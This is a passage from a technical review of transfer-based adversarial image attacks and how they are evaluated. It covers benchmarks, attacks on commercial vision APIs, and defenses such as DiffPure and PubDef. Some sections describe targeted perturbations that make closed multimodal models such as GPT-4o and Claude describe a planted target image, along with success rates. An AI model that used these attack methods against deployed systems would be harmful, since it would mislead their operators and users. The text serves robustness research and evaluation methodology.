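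Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) report that their attack, GFCS, fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images with a median of six queries, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. They assume that the networks learn similar functions, so transfer between them should be fairly easy, and they take the low query count as confirmation. But ResNet-152 and VGG-16 are both undefended convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and the assumption is most likely to hold for pairs like this.

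### What TransferBench found

*TransferBench* tests whether such claims survive less favourable conditions. Its designers argue that earlier evaluations shared three flaws: the surrogates suited the victim, the victims were undefended, and nobody checked whether the queries were necessary. The *TransferBench* slides list the eight published attacks with the number of surrogates each originally used:

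| Surrogates | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 3 | Subspace, Hybrid, DSA |
| 4 | SimbaODS, GFCS, GAA |
| 10 | DSWEA |
| 20 | BASES |

Comparing the original success rates would therefore have favored BASES, because it used a surrogate pool five to seven times larger than most of the other attacks did.

The benchmark's 17 settings differ in how closely the surrogates resemble the victim and in whether the victim is hardened. Every attack has the same query budget. The baselines include attacks that do not use the victim's outputs and one that weights all surrogates equally.

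Transfer was high when the surrogates came from the victim's family and fell sharply when they came from other families. The *TransferBench* poster concludes that most of the gains come from similarity between surrogates and victim rather than from the design of the algorithm. The published methods did worse than the baselines when the surrogates were mismatched, and robust victims remained an unsolved problem for all the methods. This agrees with *RobustBlack*, which tested 13 black-box attacks against eight ImageNet defenses and found that even advanced attacks struggled against simple adversarially trained models.

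The benchmark's abstract says that using queries to refine the weights offers "little to no benefit", and the poster makes the stronger claim that refinement never improved on the naive average. Queries did help when the attacker used them only to check whether an image had worked, without changing the weights. This approach did better than the refinement strategies.

That result is less odd than it sounds, because each query is also another attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of q attempts succeeds is

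1 − (1 − p)^q

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success, even without learning anything from the failures. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, since some images are hard to attack every time, so the true gain is smaller. But if a paper compares five queries of refinement with a single transfer attempt, some of the successes attributed to refinement will come from trying five times, so the baseline needs the same number of attempts.

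The designers of the eight attacks do not appear to have published a reply. They could fairly object that BASES, which was built to search over the weights of 20 surrogates, is at a disadvantage if the benchmark gives it a smaller pool. This objection applies less to the other attacks, most of which were designed for three or four surrogates.

*TransferBench* reports average queries per success alongside the success rate, because the average can mislead on its own. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 50 of 100 images, each at the first query, and fails on the rest. Attack B fools the victim on the same 50 at the first query and on another 40 after 20 queries each. A averages 1 query per success and B averages 9.4, although B does at least as well on every image. A curve of success rate against number of queries, starting at the first query, avoids this problem.

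### What the attacker is assumed to know

Comparisons between transfer, query and hybrid attacks go wrong most easily when the attackers know different things. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks by four assumptions:

| Assumption | Levels, from least to most knowledge |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker query the victim before sending the final image? | No; yes |
| What does the victim return? | Only its top label; scores for the k likeliest labels; scores for all labels |
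| How far does the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training data? | Not at all; partly; completely |
| How much data does the attacker have at the start? | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

The victim's output matters only if the attacker can query the victim, so there are 24 possible combinations. Twelve are empty in Suya and colleagues' classification, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps partly or not at all with the victim's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, because an attacker can easily collect similar pictures from the internet but rarely has a company's training data.

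An attacker who uses a public ImageNet model may own no data but still benefits from the data that trained it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the surrogate's training data. By that rule, the usual ImageNet benchmark is a case of complete overlap between the surrogate's and the target's training data.

The taxonomy also helps in interpreting comparisons between attacks that require different amounts of information. It counts against a new attack if it does worse than one that requires less information, since the same method was available without the extra information. A better result is much weaker evidence for the new attack, because the extra information may explain the whole difference.

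Suya and colleagues adapted Square, a random-search query attack that normally uses all the victim's scores, to a victim that returns only the score of its top label. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, it clearly outperformed NES, the only earlier attack designed for victims that return only their top-k scores. But it usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. Comparing only Square and NES would have missed that both made poor use of the score.

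The other example concerns ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose directions for its queries to the victim. The paper that introduced it compared it with Square, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first tries images computed on the surrogates, then runs Square only on the images that fail to transfer.

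| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as Square, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Hybrid-Square averages 117 queries, so most images probably needed no search. If the images that did need one took Square's usual 2,317 queries each, they made up at most about 5% of the total.

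This fits the *TransferBench* finding. In both cases, most of the benefit comes from a good transfer image and a check on whether it worked. Hybrid-Square also shows that feedback from the victim can raise success to 100%, but it does so by searching over changes to the image itself, probably with thousands of queries on the hardest images. The *TransferBench* result is about reweighting surrogates with a small number of queries, so it doesn't show that such feedback is useless in general.

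Query counts can mislead because they leave out the attacker's computation. Suya and colleagues compared two untargeted attacks that use only the label the victim model returns. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, succeeded more often at low query counts. RayS, a fast search method, succeeded far more often in the same running time. Which one is better depends on whether the attacker is more limited by queries or by computing time. The paper that introduced BayesOpt did not compare the two, although RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier.

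In the same experiments, Square's first query, which adds a random pattern before the attack has received any feedback, succeeded on about 35% of images against Inception-v3. This result is a useful control for any attack said to need only a few queries.

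## Measuring transfer to commercial vision systems

Companies such as Google and Amazon sell image recognition as a hosted service, where a customer uploads a picture and gets back labels, a caption or an answer. An experimenter who attacks such a service can't see the model, its training data or its preprocessing. The company may replace the model without notice, and it charges for every image.

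The service's labels also differ from ImageNet's. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a border collie photograph that one service may label "border collie", another "collie" and a third "animal", all of which are correct. Services also return several labels at once, each with a confidence score. The condition f(x′) ≠ y therefore has no obvious meaning, and the experimenter has to choose a substitute.

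### Early tests and the study by Mao and colleagues

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 and 2017 that images computed on a surrogate could fool hosted classifiers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu, Chen and colleagues also attacked a hosted service, and concluded that targeted attacks almost never transfer from a single surrogate. Mao, Fu and colleagues argue in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) that earlier work on cloud models had too few observations for statistical tests and no suitable metrics.

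Their own study covers Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. It has two tasks: recognizing objects from ten ImageNet classes, and classifying faces from the Adience dataset as male or female. For each task, they attacked 200 images with each of 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack, producing 36,000 adversarial images. Google does not offer gender classification. Sending each image once to every platform that supports its task takes about 250,000 requests.

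The surrogates were ResNets of three depths, a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3. Some of the ResNets started from public ImageNet weights, and some were trained on data that included augmented or adversarial images. The nine attacks were all early methods, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or about 25/255. Mao and colleagues admit that this leaves some noticeable noise and call the experiment a stress test.

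### Scoring a list of labels

They identify two obstacles to scoring. The "label inconsistency problem" is that the service's labels may be broader or narrower than the local ones. The "multiple predictions problem" is that the service may return the correct label without ranking it first. For example, AWS labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), so scoring only the top label would count this as an error.

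To handle the first problem, they looked through each platform's answers to the original images and wrote down, for every local class c, a set M_c of acceptable labels. To handle the second, they ignored labels below a confidence threshold σ. They chose 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which give lower scores, so that clean accuracy stayed high. If P is the platform's list of labels l with scores s, then

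c matches P if P contains some pair (l, s) with s > σ and l in M_c

Let c_o be the image's original class and c_t the class that the surrogate assigns to the adversarial image. The two metrics are

Misclassification rate = #{c_o does not match P} / #{images sent}

Matching rate = #{c_t matches P} / #{images sent}

Misclassification corresponds to untargeted success and matching, loosely, to targeted success. Neither implies the other. Suppose the service labels an attacked baseball image "Sports" (90%), "Golf ball" (70%) and "Baseball" (40%), and the surrogate classifies it as a golf ball. With a 50% threshold, the image counts as matched because "Golf ball" clears the threshold. Whether it also counts as misclassified depends on whether the experimenter accepted "Sports" as a correct label for baseballs.

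Mao and colleagues show that a set M_c that leaves out acceptable labels makes the misclassification rate too high and the matching rate too low, while a set that includes too many labels does the reverse. Some of their sets include broad labels such as "sports". But they built the sets from answers to clean images, so an acceptable label that appears only after the attack would count as an error.

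For gender, they took the answer with the higher confidence and reported the share of female faces classified as male and the share of male faces classified as female.

### Low averages and a few exceptions

These are the averages over all attacks and all ResNet surrogates, which make up 162 of the 180 combinations:

| Platform | Objects: misclassification | Objects: matching | Female to male | Male to female |
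|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the companies, because the tasks, label sets and thresholds all affect them.

Clean error probably accounts for part of the misclassification rates. DeepFool, CW and BLB search for very small perturbations, which should cause few new errors, but their misclassification rates still average about 9% across the four platforms, compared with 14% for all nine attacks. Much of that 9% may come from images the platforms would have misclassified without an attack.

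Some combinations of platform, attack and surrogate did far better than the average. In the study's regression model, FGSM with a pretrained VGG-16 surrogate has a fitted success rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS, compared with about 23% and 7% for CW with the same surrogate. These fitted values assume that the effects of platform, attack and surrogate are additive.

### Which laboratory conclusions carried over

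| Earlier conclusion | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than CW | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held only in part, since matching rates were low but clearly above zero |
| A larger L∞ budget greatly increases transfer | Held only in part, since success followed the L2 norm much more closely |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed |
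| VGG surrogates transfer better than other families | Failed, as no family was best overall |
| A larger gap between the top two logits increases transfer | Failed, as the gap between the top two probabilities was a better guide |

The finding about targeted attacks is weaker than it looks. The "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, so the attacker often had not chosen it. The study also doesn't report how often the answer to the clean image already matched that label, and without that baseline we can't tell how much of the matching rate is due to the attack.

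The evidence on simple surrogates is also mixed. VGG-16 outperformed the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 and the deeper VGG-19 by about 8 points, but each depth had only one set of trained weights, so the lead could come from VGG-16's particular weights. Among ResNets, depth made no difference on the object task, but the shallowest network was the best surrogate on the gender task.

Of the two object metrics, pretraining raised the matching rate by 2.0 points and lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8, although pretrained surrogates were more accurate. Mao and colleagues infer that "similarity" between surrogate and victim is hard to define. However, the effects are small and may not hold for other images or classes, because all 648 rates in the regression come from the same 200 photographs.

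When a conclusion from laboratory tests fails here, the cause may be the surrogates rather than the commercial victim. For the object task, Mao and colleagues trained some surrogates from scratch on only about 4,000 images from ten classes. For the pretrained surrogates, which had been trained on all of ImageNet, they retrained the last layer for the same ten classes. Most laboratory tests use full ImageNet models without such changes. Running the same adversarial images on ordinary public models as well as on the services would separate the two explanations. Mao and colleagues did this for ResNet depth, using a local VGG-16 as the victim, but not for most of the other conclusions.

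The advice drawn from the study, to test a service with FGSM first, also needs updating because the study includes only older attacks, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It has no momentum attacks, input transformations or generators.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

Zhao and colleagues tested those later attacks on Google Cloud Vision, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted any change in the top label as a success, so they didn't need to map labels. To limit the cost, they sent only 100 random images per attack.

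| Attack | Google Cloud Vision | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI | 61% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI | 65% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 74% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| RFA, strongly robust surrogate | 77% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| CDA | 86% | 97.8% | 82.1% |
| GAPF | 94% | 99.2% | 72.5% |

GAPF's lead over PGD is far too large to be due to chance, but most of the other differences could be. Of the 25 rates in the full results, 17 lie between 55% and 68%, and the ends of that range differ by only about the margin of error for two independent samples of 100. The test therefore supports the claim that generators did best on this service, but it can't show whether DI beats MI or even PGD.

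The lowest rates are more puzzling than the highest. PGD appears to work better on a commercial model with unknown architecture and training data than on Inception-v3, which shares the surrogate's training data. Zhao and colleagues also observe that rates on Google's model vary little between attacks, except for generator-based ones. Both patterns would appear if almost any disturbance changed many of the top labels.

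### Why the test needs a random-noise control

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) show how close the scores of the top labels can be. For a photograph of a gazelle, Google returned "Mammal" at 92%, "Gazelle" at 91% and "Vertebrate" at 90%. After they added noise and filtered it out, the top three scores were unchanged, but several lower ones had moved by a point. A shift of two points would have put "Gazelle" first, which would count as a successful attack under the top-label rule even though "Gazelle" is correct and more specific than "Mammal".

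Their own experiment used a stricter criterion, which required all the labels to change. They added impulse noise, which turns random colour values fully dark or fully bright, and raised its density in steps of 5% until the attack worked. On 100 ImageNet images, the attack needed an average density of 14.25% and always succeeded at 35%.

The impulse-noise test by Hosseini and colleagues can't serve as a control for the later test. At a density of 14.25%, impulse noise has an RMSE of at least 48 levels, three times the maximum that a 16/255 budget allows. They also tried each image repeatedly and tested the 2017 version of the service. Milder changes can also affect the labels. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that rotating an image can be enough.

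Mao and colleagues came closer to a proper control. They randomly raised or lowered every colour value by the full budget of 0.1, and redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate. The table compares the result with the study's average for computed attacks.

| Platform | Random noise, screened on a surrogate | Average of the nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
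| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Aliyun | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| AWS | 16.5% | 7.1% |

The averages include attacks with tiny perturbations, so FGSM, which uses nearly the whole budget, is a fairer comparison with the random noise. FGSM from ResNet surrogates averages about 21% over the four platforms, while the random noise averages 29%.

Mao and colleagues read this as evidence that a large L2 norm increases transfer. It also suggests that much of the measured transfer at this budget may come from general damage to the image, which needs no surrogate. The screening complicates both readings, because if they sent only noise that had fooled the surrogate, the sample would be biased towards images that are easy to disturb. Sending one random draw for every image, with no screening, would remove this problem.

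The test by Zhao and colleagues would need a separate noise control for each attack, because their PSNR figures correspond to an RMSE of about 10 levels for PGD and nearly 14 for GAPF. To match PGD's norms, the control could shift a random 39% of colour values by 16 levels and leave the rest unchanged. If this noise changed the top label on 45% of images, PGD's true contribution would be about 10 points, which is within sampling error at 100 images. GAPF would probably still be well ahead of its control, but its perturbations are coarse, so the control should include coarse noise as well as fine-grained noise, which resizing would remove.

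### Services that change during or between tests

A control is useful only if the service stays the same during the experiment. Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same images to the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services repeatedly over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. Their larger sets held 1,650 and 5,000 images, and they collected answers about every eight days. They found that the services disagreed with each other, their answers changed over time, and the companies did not clearly communicate these changes.

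Cummaudo and colleagues converted all labels to lower case because two of the three services they studied changed the capitalization of their labels during the study. An experimenter who collected labels for clean images before such a change and for adversarial images after it could have recorded a successful attack on every image if the comparison was case-sensitive.

*HAPI* (2022), a collection of about 1.76 million predictions from commercial services between 2020 and 2022, shows that the services' accuracy also changes over time, with several becoming less accurate on particular benchmarks. A higher transfer rate in a later year could therefore reflect a stronger attack, a weaker service or both.

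A commercial service's answers to the same image can vary during an experiment. To guard against this, an experimenter can send the clean, noisy and adversarial versions of each image close together and in random order, then resend some of the clean images at the end. Any difference between the first and second answers for a clean image measures how much the service varies by itself.

### Multimodal models and the judging rule

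Newer commercial systems accept an image and a question and reply in free text. Most transfer tests on these systems are targeted. The attacker chooses a target image, and the attack succeeds if the system describes the adversarial image as though it were the target. A person or another model has to judge whether the description is close enough.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, applied several rules to the same attack, called M-Attack. They used 100 of the competition images, a budget of 16/255 and surrogates trained to match images with text. Their two kinds of rule work as follows:

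- **Keyword matching.** People write several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then looks for those words, or words with similar meanings, in the victim's description. The three thresholds are a quarter, half and all of the keywords. The researchers checked 20% of the judgments by hand.
- **Caption similarity.** The victim describes both the adversarial picture and the target picture. A language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as success.

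| Victim | A quarter of keywords | Half | All | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 53% | 15% | 95% |
| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle comes from the caption rule. The instructions to the caption judge describe scores of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so the rule accepts a description that shares only a general theme with the target. On GPT-4o, the same images score from 13% to 95%, depending on what is measured.

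A larger test on 1,000 images compares results at increasing similarity thresholds. AnyAttack, an earlier method, trains a network to produce perturbations.

| Threshold | GPT-4o: AnyAttack | GPT-4o: M-Attack | Claude 3.5: AnyAttack | Claude 3.5: M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

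On GPT-4o, M-Attack leads at every threshold, and its advantage grows from about twofold at 0.3 to more than twentyfold at 0.7. On Claude 3.5, the order reverses between 0.3 and 0.5, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The judge also seems to give only a few distinct scores. The full results are identical at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and again at 0.6 and 0.7, but M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o drops by 25 points between 0.3 and 0.4. If many answers score exactly 0.3, counting scores of at least 0.3 could give a very different rate from counting only scores above 0.3.

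The study's main comparison has no clean-image control, but the results for AttackVLM, an older attack, suggest how often answers match the target's keywords by chance. Under the loosest keyword rule, its success rate on GPT-4o is 8% at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The rate does not rise with the budget, so these successes look like chance matches between pictures that share a common object. Scoring each answer against the keywords of a different, randomly chosen target would measure the rate of chance matches without more queries to the victim model.

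Li, Zhao and colleagues used a different step size for Claude 3.5 because it worked better there. This tuning on the victim slightly inflates the Claude 3.5 row. With the step size they used for the other models, the loosest keyword rate falls from 31% to 24%.

The later paper *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) keeps the keyword rule. It assigns three keywords to each image and reports a 37.0% success rate on Claude 3.5 when one match is enough. That is 6 percentage points above M-Attack's figure in the table, but both studies used only 100 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

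In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October 2026. They report success rates of up to 93% without querying the victim and up to 97% with queries. An attack succeeds if the model's answer describes the target's content rather than the original picture's. Such attacks therefore still work on newer commercial models, but the rates are hard to compare with the earlier figures because they depend heavily on how closely a description has to match the target. Both rates are maxima over several models, so the 4-point difference does not measure how much queries help against any one model.

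### Changed answers and planted answers

An untargeted rule can be even more misleading. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) distinguished between an answer that changes and an answer that contains what the attacker wanted, which a single success rate often merges. They tested four open models, so their results are evidence about the judging rule, not about the security of commercial services.

Across 6,615 pairs of clean and adversarial answers, a text-comparison program found that the two answers differed in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model rated 46.6% as substantially or completely changed. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself or something very close to it.

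The 66.4% averages a rate of 0% for BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, and 99.6% for the other pairs. A rate as high as 99.6% may reflect the sensitivity of the text comparison more than the effect of the attack. Running a slightly noisy copy of each clean image through the models would test this. The sample is also less varied than its size of 6,615 suggests, because all the adversarial photographs derive from seven originals.

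Judges also need checking. Liu and Lao compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 on about 100 pairs. The two models' agreement on planted content had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both are language models and could make the same mistakes, although the paper describes the comparison as calibration against a human labeller.

*JECA^2* (2026) makes answers easier to judge by asking commercial models only whether a manipulated picture is real or fake. It counts only pictures that the model called fake before the attack, and it treats ambiguous answers as failures. It tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, and describes its results as snapshots of the versions available at the time.

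It recommends recording the exact model identifier, date, prompt, raw answer and the program that interprets the answer. The raw answers matter most because, if a company withdraws the model and nobody can repeat the test, other researchers can still apply a stricter threshold or a different judge to the saved answers.

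## Using transfer attacks to test defenses

Designers of a defense usually measure its robustness with a white-box attack, but the attack can fail even when the defense is weak. Transfer attacks can reveal this failure. Someone with full access to a defended model can also submit an image computed on a different model, so no transfer attack can beat the best possible white-box attack at the same perturbation budget. If a transfer attack fools the defended model more often than the white-box attack did, the white-box attack missed some adversarial images.

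### Why the comparison works in only one direction

Let R be the true white-box error, the share of test images for which at least one altered image within the budget makes the victim return a wrong label. Researchers can rarely compute R, but every attack gives a lower bound on it:

R ≥ W and R ≥ T

where W is the measured white-box error and T is the transfer error on the same images. If W is 30% and T is 45%, the white-box attack missed at least 15% of the images. The defense's accuracy under attack is then at most 55%, and the 70% that the white-box test suggested is wrong.

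When a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same defense, the usual suspected cause is gradient masking, in which the defense's gradients become useless to an attacker while adversarial images still exist. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it takes its gradients from the surrogate. But a white-box attack with too few steps or a bad step size can produce the same result, so the comparison shows that the white-box result is wrong without showing why.

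Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can spoil its gradients, and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called BPDA.
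- **Stochastic gradients** come from random operations. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called EOT.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that a defense relies on obfuscated gradients. These include black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and random search that finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks found none. Of nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using white-box attacks adapted to get around the obfuscation. In their work, then, a black-box attack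 that beats a white-box one is a reason to look for a better white-box attack.

A low error rate under transfer attacks, on the other hand, is only weak evidence that a model is robust. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a model specifically to resist transfer attacks. On ImageNet it kept 63.0% accuracy under the strongest of 264 such attacks, but PGD run for enough steps on a PubDef model itself reduced accuracy to 0%. For any one image, 264 perturbations span at most 264 of the 150,528 dimensions in which a 224 by 224 colour image can change, so a model can resist all of them and still fail in other directions.

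### The test step by step

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* made transfer attacks part of a checklist for testing defenses in 2019. Its advice can be arranged as a procedure:

1. Use the dataset, norm and budget for which the designers claim robustness, and keep them the same for every attack.
2. Run the clean images through the complete defense and store the predictions.
3. Run the white-box attack on the complete defense, including any purifier or random step. Check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise its success.
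4. Compute transfer images on several surrogates. The checklist recommends a model as similar as possible to the victim, such as the same network without the defense. It also recommends an adversarially trained model and an ensemble.
5. Submit both sets of images to the defense and compare the outcomes image by image.
6. Examine the images that only the transfer attack fooled, repair the white-box attack, and run it again. One simple repair is to start the attack from those transferred images.
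7. Report accuracy against all the attacks together.

Comparing results image by image matters because averages can hide a failure. In the following made-up example, the defense classifies all 100 images correctly before the attack. Gradient masking weakens the first white-box attack, and the second is a repaired version.

| Attacks that fool the defense | Images, first white-box attack | Images, repaired attack |
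|---|---|---|
| White-box and transfer | 20 | 43 |
| White-box only | 10 | 37 |
| Transfer only | 25 | 2 |
| Neither | 45 | 18 |
| Accuracy under the white-box attack | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy under the transfer attack | 55% | 55% |
| Per-image worst-case accuracy | 45% | 18% |

The last row counts an image as correct only if the defense withstands every attack on it:

A = (1/N) · Σ minₐ 1[v(a(xₙ)) = yₙ]

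Here a(xₙ) is the image that attack a produces from the nth original, and the minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds. Using only the strongest attack in the first column would give 55%, which is 10 points too high. Even after the repair, the white-box attack fails on two images that the transfer attack succeeds on. An evaluator who saw only the two averages, 20% and 55%, would have no reason to look for these images.

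The white-box and transfer error rates also need to be computed over the same images. If the white-box test skips images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack and the transfer test includes them, those images alone can make the transfer error T larger than the white-box error W.

When a defense is randomized, counting an image as misclassified if any one of several attacks succeeds can overstate how well the attacks work. Suppose a defense misclassifies an image on 10% of runs regardless of the attack. If 20 attacks each get one run, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. The evaluator can avoid this by running each attack's finished image through the defense several times, choosing the attack with the highest error rate, and measuring that rate again on new runs.

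### Leaderboards and masked gradients

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, has relied mainly on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of them, the random-search query attack Square, needs no gradients and so serves as a check for masked gradients. None of the four is a transfer attack.

A fixed set of attacks can still overestimate a defense's robustness. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They note that AutoAttack may be a poor choice for randomized defenses.

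Designers also still publish defenses that mask gradients. In the title of a 2024 paper, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr state that the defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" is not robust and attribute this to gradient masking. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) cite the paper in *Defense That Attacks*.

### Does transfer refute DiffPure?

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 13.1% of PGD images from ResNet-50 fool DiffPure, compared with 62.0% of images from the generator CDA. They conclude that DiffPure "provides a false sense of security" and say that the successful perturbations are within the norm bounds for which DiffPure's designers claimed robustness.

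The original evaluation of DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), does not support that description of the bounds. The table lists the perturbation budgets from that evaluation beside the one Zhao and colleagues used. The noise level is the amount of noise DiffPure adds to an image before cleaning it.

| Test | Budget | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
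|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.15 | 71.16% | 44.39% |
| Original, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Original, detecting eyeglasses in faces | 16/255 | 0.5 | 93.77% | 90.63% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ImageNet, CDA | 16/255 | 0.15 | 91.7% | 38.0% |

The ImageNet claim covers perturbations only up to 4/255, a quarter of the budget Zhao and colleagues used. The designers also tested 16/255, but only on a simple face classification task and with much more noise. Zhao and colleagues kept the noise level the designers had chosen for small ImageNet perturbations. Raising it might remove more of a large perturbation while somewhat lowering accuracy on clean images.

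The transfer result is also less surprising given the original white-box result. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the white-box attack made DiffPure misclassify 37.6% of the ImageNet images it had otherwise classified correctly. CDA did the same for at least 58.6%, with four times the budget. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two tests used different images, but both are consistent with DiffPure working as its designers reported.

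Zhao and colleagues tested only undefended models at 8/255, so their results don't show how CDA performs against DiffPure at that budget. CDA weakens sharply on undefended models at this smaller budget, so it would probably weaken against DiffPure too.

The study also lacks the comparison that the masking test requires, because the 13.1% and the 62.0% both come from transfer attacks, and Zhao and colleagues ran no white-box attack on DiffPure. The gap between the two figures does show that an evaluator who used only PGD images would badly overestimate DiffPure's robustness at 16/255.

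Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of perturbation. They argue that because DiffPure adds and removes fine-grained noise, it removes fine-grained perturbations but leaves the smooth, coarse patterns that generators produce. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fits this account. In it, the patch-wise attack, which spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels, fools DiffPure on 38.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI. This is despite the patch-wise attack having a lower success rate than MI on three of the four undefended transformers.

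So the transfer experiment doesn't show that DiffPure fails within its claimed bound, though better white-box attacks have shown that its designers overestimated its robustness, at least on CIFAR-10. To compute an exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through dozens of denoising steps, which takes more memory with each step. The designers avoided this by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. But Lee and Kim point out that the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

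They replaced the long denoising process with one that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, then computed gradients through it directly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is also a diffusion-based purifier, while DISCO purifies images without diffusion.

| Defense | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
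| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

These tests respect the claimed budget, so they contradict the original estimates. Two later papers on diffusion purifiers support the same conclusion. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard white-box attacks to unusable gradients, memory limits and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) found that tests of DiffPure were still insufficient and introduced a stronger white-box attack.

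For ImageNet, a proper transfer test would run CDA and a repaired white-box attack on the same images at 4/255. The purifier test at 4/255 in the July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities comes closest to this. Its attack usually succeeded, but the surrogate and the victims shared a classifier.

### What PubDef claims

PubDef makes a narrower claim than DiffPure. In its threat model, the defender keeps the model's weights secret. The attacker can download public models and run known attacks on them, but cannot train a network or send the many queries that a query attack needs. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that attacks from public models are the easiest to mount, and that companies can use other measures, such as query limits, against the rest.

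Ordinary adversarial training computes new adversarial images as the model's weights change. PubDef instead uses PGD images computed on public models, which the defender can prepare before training starts. If x′ᵢ is the version of image x from the ith surrogate, the basic training loss is

J(x, y) + Σ πᵢ · J(x′ᵢ, y)

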